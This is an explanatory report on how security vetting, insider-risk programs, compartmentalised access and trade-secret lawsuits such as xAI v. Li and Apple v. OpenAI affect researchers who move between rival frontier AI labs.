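# How insider-risk programs and security vetting affect hiring from rival AI labs

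## What does a researcher pass through between leaving one AI lab and working at another?

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They compete for a fairly small group of researchers and often recruit from one another. They also have secrets that competitors and foreign governments want, and some employees are among the people best placed to take them. So labs screen the people they hire and limit what employees can see. These precautions apply to everyone, but they raise particular questions about a rival hire, meaning a researcher who joins one frontier lab directly from another.

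Moves between AI labs are common. The British firm Zeki Data used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. Nolan (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that, of those who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. According to the same data, Anthropic's research and engineering staff was growing by about 152% a year. At that pace, at least 60% of those staff have been there for less than a year, so whoever runs the checks has many new hires to vet.

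Zeki did not separately count safety researchers, whose research and testing is meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. The evidence on their moves is mostly a handful of named cases. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 and joined Anthropic the same month, according to The Verge's *OpenAI researcher who resigned over safety concerns joins Anthropic*. As he left, he criticised OpenAI for putting "shiny products" ahead of safety, and Fortune (2025) suggested that Anthropic's commitment to safety had attracted other engineers too. Andrea Vallone, who had led OpenAI's work on how models should respond to users in emotional distress, made the same move in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. A few weeks later, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as its head of preparedness, a job it had advertised at up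 to $555,000 a year, according to Tang (2026), *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic*. Leike plainly moved out of conviction, but others may move for a bigger job or more money.

Safety researchers could have a stronger reason to move later on, if one lab pulls well ahead of the rest. The models most in need of study would then be inside that lab, and researchers elsewhere might want to join it at short notice. Scandinaro already described his new job with similar urgency, writing that there was a lot to do and "not much time to do it", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. But the leading lab would also have the most to protect. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft rules for the strictest grade of lab security, and a primary use case is a lab close to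 automating AI research. The rules are meant to let labs put this protection in place within six months of deciding to. Someone who applies late might therefore arrive just as security tightens.

### What the labs are guarding

The two assets that matter most here are model weights and algorithmic insights. Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it behaves. Anyone who copies them can run the model. Algorithmic insights are the research methods and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, points out that a lab can keep its weights on a few well-guarded servers, but insights sit in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Insights are also very valuable. About every eight months between 2012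 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power that language models needed to reach a given level of performance.

Researchers who move to a rival lab can't carry a frontier model's weights in their memory, but they do take some of their former lab's insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. A thief who learned the method before it was published could have used it to improve every model they trained afterwards, even without stealing a model. Such knowledge can keep its value for anywhere from weeks to years, which affects how much a waiting period between jobs can protect.

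Insider risk is the chance that someone with authorised access will leak, steal or sabotage something, on purpose or by accident. The specialists RAND consulted worried a good deal about accidental leaks, such as an employee letting something slip in a casual conversation or a conference talk. An insider-risk program is the staff, rules and monitoring an organisation uses to prevent and detect such harm. It includes vetting, which means checking a person's history, contacts and reliability before granting access and again afterwards.

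Besides vetting people, the other main tool is to restrict information to compartments, each open only to people on an approved list. To be "read in" is to join that list formally. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a researcher who selects training data and needs to know how another team's secret training recipe depends on that data. In a lab without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. In a lab with formal compartments, she never sees the recipe; someone on the approved list writes her a summary that leaves out the techniques, and a monitoring system logs the transfer. She gets her answer more slowly and can't read further to answer follow-up questions.

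How much security a lab should have depends on which attackers it expects. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, RAND, 2024) defines five security levels, each corresponding to a class of attacker. The 2026 RAND report extends the scale to algorithmic insights.

| Level | Attacker the level is meant to stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
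| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy opening | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, and insiders such as disgruntled employees | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has far fewer resources but starts with access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
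| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

The claim made for SL5, the top level, is deliberately weak, since a system need only be one that could "plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations. The scale first covers insider threats at SL3, where the RAND benchmark for insights also introduces screening of new hires and formal compartments. The benchmark adds staff with government clearance, or an equivalent check, only at SL5. A lab can protect different assets to different levels, such as its weights to SL4 and its insights to SL2 if it thinks thieves are more likely to target the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that most frontier developers may already be taking the measures at the lower levels, which would mean that the heavier burdens on new hires are largely still to come.

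### From resignation to first result

Petra, an invented researcher, works at an AI lab in San Francisco on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. A competitor across town wants to hire her for the same work.

A researcher first encounters security screening around the time of the offer. Anthropic's *Employment Privacy Policy* (2025), which covers applicants and staff in the United States, provides for screening after the company decides to hire someone but before it makes a formal offer. Depending on the role, the company may confirm work history and qualifications with referees, search lists of sanctioned or politically exposed people, and run a basic criminal records check where the law allows it. OpenAI also mentions background checks in an advertisement for a safety researcher in San Francisco, and the advertisement's legal notice refers to withdrawing a conditional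 offer. Every hire can expect checks of this kind, and none of those on Anthropic's list depends on whether the last employer was a competitor. Stricter schemes, including the five vetting tiers in the SL5 draft, look much further into a person's life.

Petra would be rash to resign before she has the result of the check. Suppose, for illustration, that the check takes three weeks and her notice period is four. If she resigns at once, the check finishes during her notice period and doesn't delay her start. If she waits for the result, she starts three weeks later, but she spends those weeks doing safety research at her old lab. Her new employer loses some of her time, though the field may lose very little unless her new work is much more urgent than her current work.

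Then she serves her notice, or spends it at home on full pay (garden leave). Her old lab closes her accounts and takes back her laptop. These exit procedures belong to SL2 on the RAND benchmark, and a lab has more reason to cut off access early when it knows the leaver is going to a competitor. Non-competes, unvested pay and visas can also delay or prevent a move, and would do so even if no lab had an insider-risk program. Non-competes for senior researchers at Google DeepMind last up to a year, according to former employees cited by TechSpot, although California bans such agreements.

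People also take time off between jobs. When John Jumper announced in June 2026 that he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic, he said he would first take some time to recharge, according to Mint's *Google DeepMind loses Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic*. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, planned a gap of about two weeks between leaving a philanthropic funder and joining the lab. Leike left one lab and joined another within a single month. A gap between jobs is therefore poor evidence of slow vetting, and a short gap shows only that the person could start work, not what they were allowed to see after starting.

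On her first day Petra signs a confidentiality agreement, as everyone does. Because she comes from a rival lab, her new employer also has good reason to make her promise in writing that she has brought no files from her old one. Elon Musk's company xAI has sued an engineer who went to OpenAI, claiming that he took confidential material, and OpenAI and Apple have been in litigation over similar claims about poached staff, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mint carried. Someone arriving from a university may well have secrets to keep, but a competitor is much less likely to sue over the hire.

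Petra next receives a laptop, an email address and accounts on the ordinary internal systems, as all hires do. All hires also work under some degree of observation, as Anthropic reserves the right to monitor, as far as the law permits, everything that people create, send, download or store on its systems. Petra can now read general documentation, meet her team and learn the tools. Someone in a routine job might never need much more access than this.

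That is not enough for Petra, because the projects she came for may be in compartments. Some labs, including OpenAI, restrict parts of their research this way. Someone has to decide that she needs to know about a project, add her to the list and perhaps have her sign a further agreement. Any newcomer to the project faces this step, including a colleague transferring from another team, but people inside the company can vouch for the colleague's record there, whereas Petra's record is at a competitor and the people who know her work best are still there. A manager might naturally hesitate longer over her, or show her the project a piece at a time. This is an inference from her position, and none of the labs' published hiring rules described here call for it.

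The last stage is getting access to unreleased models, and how much access a safety researcher needs depends on the work. Someone who tests a model by sending it questions doesn't need the weights, but interpretability research involves looking directly at the model's internals. Thiergart and colleagues would put the systems for that research in the same sealed enclosures as the training systems, where only tested and signed code may run. At least one major branch of safety research therefore requires working close to a lab's most valuable property. Under rules like these, Petra would need some of the most closely guarded access in the building.

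Once the researcher has access, she still has to learn an unfamiliar codebase, find out what her colleagues have tried, and wait for computing time. It may be weeks before she produces a useful result, and this delay would occur even at a lab with no secrets.

### Three kinds of cost

Security can cost Petra's new lab, and the wider effort to make AI safe, in three ways that are easy to run together.

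The simplest effect of vetting is delay before starting, meaning the time it adds between a researcher's acceptance and her first day. If the check runs alongside a four-week notice period, a three-week check adds nothing, while a three-month check would add about two months.

Restricted access after a researcher starts is harder to see than a delayed start. Petra is on the payroll and her old lab has fully lost her, but she works on a less sensitive problem or from summaries while she waits for access to restricted work. In the worst case, that access never comes and she spends a year on the second-best version of her project. A lab can shorten the delay before she starts by granting provisional access, which lets her begin limited work during vetting. This helps if there is useful work outside the restricted projects; otherwise, she still has to wait to do anything useful after she starts.

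Vetting and security conditions can also prevent a hire. A manager with an urgent vacancy may pass over a candidate who looks slow to vet, and a candidate may decline after reading the conditions. The RAND benchmark for SL4 includes travel restrictions, reporting of personal relationships and reviews of publications, and the one for SL5 raises the possibility of living quarters on site. Many good researchers would turn down a job with such conditions.

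There is almost no record of people who were put off applying. The closest evidence concerns a different kind of secrecy, limits on publishing research. Google DeepMind tightened its publication rules, with a six-month embargo on some sensitive papers, in a period when its ratio of arrivals to departures was falling, from about 12 to 1 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 to 1 in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's researchers told Nolan that the rules may have weakened one of the lab's main attractions for scientists. But current and former staff also mentioned rivals' cash offers, low morale and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public, any of which could account for much of the fall.

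## What risks does a hire from a rival bring, and how do labs guard against them?

Petra's new lab takes on two risks by hiring her. She may take its secrets to her old employer, her next one or a foreign government. She may also bring in her old employer's secrets, and the new lab may then have to defend itself in court.

Any employee could leak a lab's secrets, but the risk of bringing in someone else's secrets arises mostly with people who come from a competitor. The lab limits what Petra can see to prevent leaks. It also limits what she may bring with her and what her colleagues may ask her, and it might keep her off work that resembles her last project, so that other people's secrets stay out.

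### Secrets carried out

For their RAND report on algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts in AI research, safety, hardware and software security. Ten attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and the other ten contributed separately. The experts answered yes or no on whether attackers of a given strength could use each method of stealing insights, and whether defenders could counter it. The RAND team turned these answers into scores on a five-point scale and compared the two sets to find where a draft security level was too weak or too strict.

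The team listed 44 attack methods, from exploiting out-of-date software to an armed break-in. Seven fall under human intelligence, which means getting secrets through people, such as by bribery, seduction or coaxing information out of someone in conversation. The workshop participants consistently gave this group the highest priority.

One of the seven is candidate placement, in which an attacker gets its own agent hired. The RAND team thinks planted staff are hard to detect, and relies mainly on compartmentalized access to limit how much any one of them can reach. Such an agent could just as well come from a university or a start-up as from a rival lab, and the report's main findings don't single out rival hires.

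Another is the risk from former employees. The experts thought that even an amateur with a few days and $1,000 could exploit it, because it depends more on careless procedures at the lab than on the attacker's skill. Like every rival hire, Petra is a former employee, so this finding applies to her. But the lab she left bears the risk and is responsible for running a proper exit procedure. Her new lab will face the same risk when she leaves.

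A lab also can't assume that its best ideas will be hard to carry away. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues saw no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend. Their example is the attention mechanism, the central part of the transformer, which is the design behind modern language models. Workshop participants said an idea like that could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

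All of this is expert opinion about what attackers could do. It includes no count of actual thefts, and labs can't use it to judge whether people from rivals leak more than anyone else.

In one of the two best-known criminal cases, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, in January 2026 of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology on behalf of China, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. Ding took the information while he worked at Google. The case is strong evidence that insiders steal from AI companies, but it didn't involve a hire from a rival lab.

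In the other case, OpenAI staff found a recording device at the end of September 2026 in a conference room where colleagues often discussed research and business plans. It was plugged into a television and hidden in toilet paper, according to Yeni Şafak's *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over 'covert recording device'*. Prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company, with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November. A judge first refused bail but later released him on a $1 million bond, and the trial should begin in January, according to The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026).

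The complaint does not accuse Alfozan of spying. Prosecutors suggested he may have wanted to improve his business prospects, help a foreign government, or both, according to Khaleej Times' *US judge orders engineer held without bail in OpenAI recording device case* (2026). His lawyer called the allegations completely out of character. OpenAI says it has found no sign that anyone improperly accessed or extracted model weights, source code or customer data.

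Alfozan was not a rival hire either. According to The National, his LinkedIn profile lists internships at Meta, Microsoft and SAP, but those came before he moved to California in 2015. He joined OpenAI's product team in July 2025, the year he finished a master's degree at Berkeley. If the allegations are true, his possible next employer looks more relevant than any previous one. According to NDTV, a court filing describes regular contact between him and a Saudi royal who was trying to recruit him for a new AI venture.

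He had also been at OpenAI for more than a year before the device appeared, so there may have been nothing for a check at the time of hiring to find. Aviv Nahum, who runs a company that sells tools for detecting insider risk, told the Wall Street Journal, in an article carried by Mint, that companies tend to verify who someone is and then trust what they do, and so miss threats that develop later. Nahum has a product to sell, but his argument is sound, and it applies equally to hires from rivals and to everyone else.

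The case closest to the fear that a hire from a rival will leak secrets is OpenAI's accusation against Apple. OpenAI says that an engineer joined it from Apple on 2 December 2025 and left on 2 June 2026 to return to Apple. According to Libnanews' *Industrial secrets*, OpenAI claims that the engineer sent confidential documents to personal accounts while working there, including a 76-page one about an unreleased component, and presented details of OpenAI's device projects to Apple managers in July. Apple denies using the engineer to get OpenAI's secrets, and no court has ruled on the claim. Even if it is true, the secrets concerned a consumer gadget, and Apple is not a frontier lab. This single disputed allegation is weak grounds for treating every researcher from a rival as a likely leaker.

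In training sessions, OpenAI has warned staff that competitors, as well as state-sponsored groups, might seek company information, Mint reported. In one scenario, a friendly stranger at a playground turns out to be a spy. Labs have also begun to advertise openly for counter-intelligence staff, mostly at salaries between $200,000 and $500,000, according to The Straits Times' *Help wanted*. These measures cover the whole workforce, as does the screening of new hires that RAND recommends from SL3 upwards.

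### What trade-secret law forbids

The risk that a hire will bring in a rival's secrets depends on what the law counts as a secret. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, information qualifies if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it. The act prohibits acquiring such information by improper means, such as theft or inducing someone to break a promise of secrecy. It also prohibits using or disclosing the information without permission if you know, or ought to know, that it reached you that way. So a new employer can be liable as well as the person it hired, but not just for hiring them. In comments reposted by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, the litigator Sarah Tishler said that a company suing under the act has to show that its competitor actually received the secrets and used them.

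Researchers are free to take their general skills to a new lab. Petra may use everything she has learned about doing interpretability well, including her judgement about which questions are worth asking, and anything in print. She may not take her old lab's unpublished code, or rebuild from memory a secret method that she promised to keep confidential. Letting researchers take their skills has a practical reason too. The law professor Orly Lobel told the Daily Journal that employees wouldn't get outside offers if they couldn't talk up their experience and knowledge to other employers.

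The two are hard to separate in what one person knows, as failed experiments show. In its complaint against OpenAI, Apple (2026) includes among its trade secrets "negative know-how", meaning knowledge of which approaches its engineers tested, rejected or refined. AI researchers have a great deal of this knowledge. If Petra spent six months learning that a promising technique doesn't work, she is very unlikely to propose it at her new lab, and nobody could tell whether she was using a secret or just good research judgment.

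Her old lab might therefore argue that she can't do the new job without drawing on its secrets, so a court should bar her from it even though she has taken nothing. Lawyers call this "inevitable disclosure". A federal appeals court accepted the argument in *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995) and kept a PepsiCo manager out of a job at a rival drinks maker for several months. California's Court of Appeal rejected it in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002) because it would in effect impose a non-compete on someone who had never agreed to one. The federal act also allows a court to put conditions on a person's new job only if there is evidence that the person threatens to misuse secrets, not merely because of what the person knows.

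For moves between labs in San Francisco, this means Petra's old employer can't delay her start just because of what she remembers. It needs evidence that she copied something or intends to misuse what she knows.

### The xAI suits

Musk's company xAI said it had such evidence against Xuechen Li, an engineer who had helped train its chatbot Grok and had accepted a job at OpenAI starting on 19 August 2025. According to The Deep Dive's *xAI Seeks Emergency Order to Block Ex-Employee From Starting at OpenAI*, xAI's security monitoring detected the alleged copying on 11 August, and Li later admitted in writing that he had taken company files and tried to hide it. The company sued him at the end of August.

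On 2 September Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred Li from any role at OpenAI involving generative AI, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI wins early order blocking engineer from sharing tech with OpenAI* (2025) reported. He was also barred from discussing the subject with anyone there. xAI had asked for the bar to last until Li had deleted all its confidential information. The judge set no fixed end date and made the order last until xAI gave a confirmation, according to Legal Era's *US District Court restrains former employee of Elon Musk's xAI from sharing*. That gave xAI some control over how long the delay would last. Li also faced a criminal investigation, and OpenAI has since said that he never worked for it.

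This is the clearest documented case of trade-secret law keeping a researcher from a job at a rival lab. The order followed an accusation that Li had copied files, so it is consistent with California's refusal to presume that someone will misuse what they know. Neither what Li remembered nor any precaution by OpenAI kept him from the job.

In September 2025 xAI also sued OpenAI itself, pointing to eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time. xAI accused two of them of stealing source code while they were talking to an OpenAI recruiter, but did not allege that the recruiter had told them to, according to Engadget's *xAI's trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI has been dismissed*. Judge Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 because it alleged no facts suggesting that OpenAI had induced the thefts or that the former employees had used stolen secrets at OpenAI, as Claims Journal's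 *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now* (2026) reported.

A second version of xAI's lawsuit focused on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI argued that OpenAI was falling behind in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, and that it wanted to find out how xAI had built Grok 4. OpenAI's lawyers replied that OpenAI didn't need anyone's trade secrets, especially not those of a company that was "failing in the marketplace", according to The Law Reporters' *US Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

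Lin dismissed this version on 15 June 2026 and did not allow xAI to amend it again. She wrote that talking about past work is a routine part of recruiting, and that a contrary ruling could expose employers to liability "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets dismissed*. The ruling reassures labs that they can interview a direct competitor's researcher about past work, and hire several of that researcher's colleagues around the same time, without being presumed to have stolen anything. It did not cover xAI's separate case against Li.

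### Apple's suit against OpenAI

Apple's case has gone further, largely because its allegations concern how OpenAI recruits. On 10 July 2026, Apple sued OpenAI, its hardware subsidiary io Products and two former Apple employees. The secrets at issue concern batteries, metal finishes and circuit boards, so the case has little bearing on AI research itself. But more than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI, and hiring that many people from one company raises much the same questions as hiring from another lab.

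The first individual defendant, Chang Liu, left Apple for OpenAI in January 2026 after eight years as an electrical engineer. Apple alleges that he kept a work laptop, found that a login fault still let him into the company's network storage, and downloaded dozens of confidential files while developing hardware for OpenAI. It also accuses him of telling a former colleague what to study for her OpenAI interview and how to copy files without alerting the security team.

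The second is Tang Tan, OpenAI's hardware chief, who had spent 24 years at Apple. According to the complaint, Tan told candidates who still worked at Apple to bring "actual parts" to their interviews for "show and tell", and advised new hires not to tell Apple where they were going. If true, this goes well beyond asking candidates to describe their last job. Mark Lemley of Stanford Law School said in Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026) that hiring hundreds of Apple's people is lawful in California, but that OpenAI has a problem if they took confidential documents and it is using them.

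OpenAI denies all of this. Its *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026) says that Apple often fails to shut off access when people leave, and that Liu's former colleagues kept asking him for help. OpenAI published some of their messages. A few days after his last day, Liu told a colleague to sign out of his message account on an Apple laptop because his new company's material might show up there. In March, an Apple employee who was asking Liu technical questions added colleagues to the conversation, and someone on the thread called it "highly irregular" and asked to be removed. OpenAI chose which messages to publish, and they don't address the allegation about downloaded files, but they show how secrets could leak both ways between friends who still share an account, even if nobody means to steal them.

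OpenAI also blames Apple's exit procedures. In a filing that Seetharaman reported in August, it argued that Apple escorts departing employees off the premises at once, leaving them too little time to return devices, transfer files and hand over their work. OpenAI also said that Apple staff use personal iCloud accounts for work documents, which makes personal and work files hard to separate. OpenAI has an obvious interest in blaming Apple. Still, a lab that cuts off a departing researcher within minutes to stop her taking anything may leave her with files she had no chance to return, which creates a problem for her next employer.

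OpenAI argued in its motion to dismiss that Apple had never properly identified which information was secret (MacRumors, 2026). Apple replied that OpenAI's defences were disputes about facts, which the court should settle after both sides had exchanged evidence.

Much of that exchange has concerned hiring. In October Judge Edward Davila ordered OpenAI to hand over interview guides, instructions and scripts that might mention Apple technology, but refused Apple fast-tracked access to OpenAI's hardware research, according to Infobae's *Un juez ordenó a OpenAI entregarle a Apple sus registros de contratación* (2026). At a hearing on 14 October he said he was "highly likely" to side with Apple on an injunction. OpenAI then promised not to use the disputed information while the case continues, a promise the judge can enforce. It also agreed to collect forensic images of 14 employees' devices,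 according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple*.

On 27 November OpenAI filed counterclaims, including its accusation about the engineer who returned to Apple. It also argues that Apple's confidentiality agreements are too broad, and objects to terms that bar former employees from recruiting their old colleagues for a year. According to *Apple vs OpenAI* (2026), the trial is due to begin on 19 July 2027, and neither side has proved any theft in court.

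### Paperwork or delay?

When Petra arrives, a careful employer could have her sign a statement that she has brought no confidential material, forbid her to open old files, check her devices, and keep her away from work too close to her last job. The filings only partly show which of these measures labs use.

OpenAI comes closest to stating a rule, saying Tan has always been clear with his team that they "must not use" confidential information from other companies. In its published defence, OpenAI doesn't mention signed statements, device checks or limits on a newcomer's first assignments. Apple told the court that it has policies against using former employers' secrets. xAI's complaint against Li listed background checks, security training and encryption, according to PPC Land, but those mainly stop secrets from leaving the company.

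Apple, Liu's former employer, says it makes all employees sign an agreement not to take confidential documents when they leave, reminds them of it on the way out and collects their devices. The agreement didn't prevent the dispute with Liu, who by Apple's account had signed it years earlier and then ignored requests for an exit interview.

Labs' rules for new hires could soon become more formal. In late October, the judge in Apple's case against OpenAI allowed Apple's lawyers to question OpenAI about its hiring interviews and its steps to stop people from using Apple's information, according to TecnoAndroid's *Apple contro OpenAI, il giudice autorizza l'esame di un Mac mini*. A lab can answer such questions better with a signed form and dated interview instructions than with a manager's spoken warning, and labs' lawyers will probably conclude this whoever wins the case.

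For Petra, most of this would be paperwork. She loses nothing by signing the statement if it's true. It would help to spend an evening signing out of shared accounts and checking that no work files have synced to her phone, ideally before she hands in her old laptop. A device check might take a day or so, and she could attend her induction during that time.

Limiting the new hire's first assignments is the only precaution that could really slow her down, and the effect depends on how broad the limit is. Suppose her old team had a secret method for tracing how a model plans ahead. A narrow rule would stop her from rebuilding that method but let her study the same question in other ways. A broad rule would keep her off the whole question for six months, even though it may be the reason the lab hired her, and would waste much of what she knows. The broad rule still appeals to a nervous security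 team because it would reduce both risks, since work far from her old project would probably also be far from the new lab's most closely guarded research.

There is no public evidence that any frontier lab applies the broad rule to researchers from rivals. The available evidence suggests otherwise, at least for hardware. Apple's complaint alleges that Liu was developing products for OpenAI within weeks of leaving Apple, in the same line of work as before. That account is inconsistent with a long quarantine at OpenAI for competitors' engineers.

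Lawsuits have caused more disruption than these precautions, and can still cause it long after someone has started. Li lost the job before he began, but Liu has been at OpenAI for most of a year, and Apple's lawyers may examine his use of AI tools since 23 January, including his exchanges with ChatGPT and Claude, along with some personal experiments on a Mac mini. Researchers in his position have to answer questions under oath about work that may be half finished, while their employer worries about letting them continue it.

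## What vetting does a new hire face, and how long does it take?

Judging by Anthropic's hiring policy and OpenAI's job advertisement, a researcher who joins a frontier lab today probably faces little more than an ordinary commercial background check. Security specialists have drafted much more demanding schemes, with long questionnaires, interviews and reports on foreign contacts. If labs adopt these, vetting could start to cause real delays for all new hires, including those from rival labs.

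Policies and advertisements are weak evidence of what labs do in practice. Anthropic's policy lists what the company may check, depending on the role, so an outsider can't tell how many of its interpretability researchers have had a criminal records check, or whether anyone has failed one. xAI's complaint against Xuechen Li is slightly better evidence, since it lists background checks among the company's existing precautions. But a company suing over trade secrets has to show that it took reasonable care to protect them, so xAI had good reason to describe its precautions generously.

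In February 2026, Anthropic wasn't claiming that its vetting, or any other measure, would stop a well-trained spy. Its risk report from that month, quoted in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), put "sophisticated insiders" outside the scope of the security standard the company was then applying. An employee working with a foreign intelligence service would be one example.

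Regulators may soon learn more than the public about how labs vet new hires. Laws in California and New York require frontier developers to describe how they manage the risks of using their own models internally, but set no minimum standard for managing them. Delaney and colleagues would have labs report how they check people before hiring them for high-risk roles, how often staff break security rules, and how many people the insider-risk program has flagged. They accept that this goes beyond current practice. Because a detailed account could help a malicious insider, they want most of it to go to regulators in a confidential annex, so a lab could follow their advice without publishing anything new about its vetting.

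Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Security Priorities* that ordinary background checks typically cover only criminal records and past employment. These checks don't show whether someone has money troubles that a blackmailer could exploit, or a worrying contact in a foreign intelligence service. Gekker and colleagues give two examples of insider threats: North Korean operatives who got American IT jobs with stolen identities and AI-generated photographs, and Linwei Ding's thefts from Google.

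We can't learn much about hires from rival labs from either example. A researcher with ten published papers and several former colleagues at the new lab is very unlikely to be an invented person. Ding had been at Google for about three years before he began copying files, so a deeper check on arrival might well have found nothing. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted also gave better background checks a fairly modest endorsement, ranking them tenth for cost-effectiveness among possible security projects and leaving them out of the ten most important.

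### How the checks get heavier

At SL3, the RAND benchmark calls for screening new hires only in relevant roles, such as security staff and researchers who work closely with secret methods. A lab can use a commercial screening firm or a government service. SL3 also includes software that monitors each person's normal use of the company's systems and raises an alert when the pattern changes, for instance when someone opens a compartment by a new route or suddenly reads far more data. Security staff randomly check desks and devices as well.

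A new hire has no normal pattern of activity yet, and almost everything she opens is new to her, so the software may well flag her more often in her first weeks. It would do the same to someone hired straight out of university.

At SL4, security measures extend beyond the office. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a surveillance program that combines door records, trips to high-risk places, unusual meetings and the content of people's communications. Staff need approval for foreign travel. Those with the most sensitive access must disclose any relationship that could create a conflict of interest or expose them to pressure. People in powerful roles must take holidays, partly so that whoever covers for them might notice something odd. Guards may search bags and clothing when staff leave a secure room.

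SL5 restricts certain insights to people cleared within one country's system or vetted to an equivalent standard, and it gives foreign nationals no routine access. This could permanently exclude a foreign researcher from the work she joined the lab to do. SL5 also rules out working on these insights from home.

The experts RAND consulted argued a good deal about measures that would badly hurt productivity or a lab's culture. Most agreed that the threat was real and that strong security would be disruptive. They disagreed about whether protecting a particular lab's secrets was worth the disruption, which is hard to settle in general.

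The SL5 draft of March 2026, by Thiergart and colleagues, proposes a fuller vetting scheme. Every position in a company would have one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, depending on how close it is to the most protected models and the systems around them. Staff at every level would fill in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the US government's security clearance form, which covers ten years of homes and jobs, as well as foreign contacts, travel, debts and drug use. The private version would rely on sources that a company can lawfully consult.

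| Level | Checks on the person | What the person agrees to |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Questionnaire and baseline checks, repeated every 18 months | Confidentiality and monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Questionnaire and checks | The same as SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Questionnaire and deeper checks | Also to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Also verified interviews with the person and with referees | Also to give notice of travel and follow two-person approval rules |
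| SenL-5 | The same kinds of interview, with everything repeated every 13 months | Also to follow special rules for handling weights and accept restrictions after leaving |

Over three years, someone at the bottom level and someone at the top would each be rescreened twice, so the gap between 18 and 13 months matters little. The levels differ more in their interviews and monitoring. Monitoring ranges from periodic criminal checks and account audits at the bottom to close observation of work in compartments at the top. Moving to a higher-level job also triggers a fresh screening, so a researcher could clear one check on arrival and face another when she changes projects.

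The draft describes SenL-5 as a level for custodians of model weights, but more people might need it. Every access point to the protected network would be inside guarded areas called Red Zones, which only SenL-5 staff may enter unescorted. A SenL-4 researcher would need a SenL-5 escort the whole time, and someone would have to log what she did there. If Petra's work were on that network, she might need the strictest check just to work at her own desk, even if she were never in charge of any weights. The lab would have to find many escorts or put many researchers through the top-level check.

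The task force has kept revising these rules, with the latest update dated 4 June 2026 (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026, *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard*). The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, which seems to come from a preview copy of that edition, no longer mentions the Private SF-86 and calls vetting at the highest levels an active area of research. It gives labs the option of running the SenL scheme themselves or relying on government investigators through a formal partnership, which would give the strongest assurance but might require new legal powers.

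AI companies may get government help with vetting. A presidential memorandum of early June 2026 directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to build partnerships with willing AI companies. It listed "assisting with personnel vetting" as one kind of help, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*.

### What California lets an employer ask

Several of the leading labs are in or near San Francisco, and California limits how far a private employer can investigate a new hire. The main law, the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, covers reports that an outside agency compiles on a person's character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of life. Before ordering one, the employer must explain in a separate document what the report will cover and who will prepare it. It must also get the new hire's written consent and offer them a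 copy. The agency generally can't report convictions more than seven years old. An employer or agency that breaks the rules can owe the person at least $10,000.

For Petra, giving consent takes about five minutes. The law causes more trouble when a check is meant to catch a spy, because a real agent would learn about the check beforehand and could later read the findings. Lawyers also usually read the act as requiring new notice and consent for each report, which is awkward for a lab that wants to keep watching for changes in someone's debts or contacts. Thiergart and colleagues name the act in their list of open questions and ask whether monitoring is feasible in California at all.

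However, the act lets an employer that already suspects someone of misconduct order a report without telling them first. Most of the rules apply to outside agencies, so a lab's own security team can interview people, although it normally has to share any public records it collects. The complaint about counterintelligence is therefore fairly strong when a lab wants an outside firm to rescreen thousands of people it has no evidence against, but much weaker when the lab already has a suspect.

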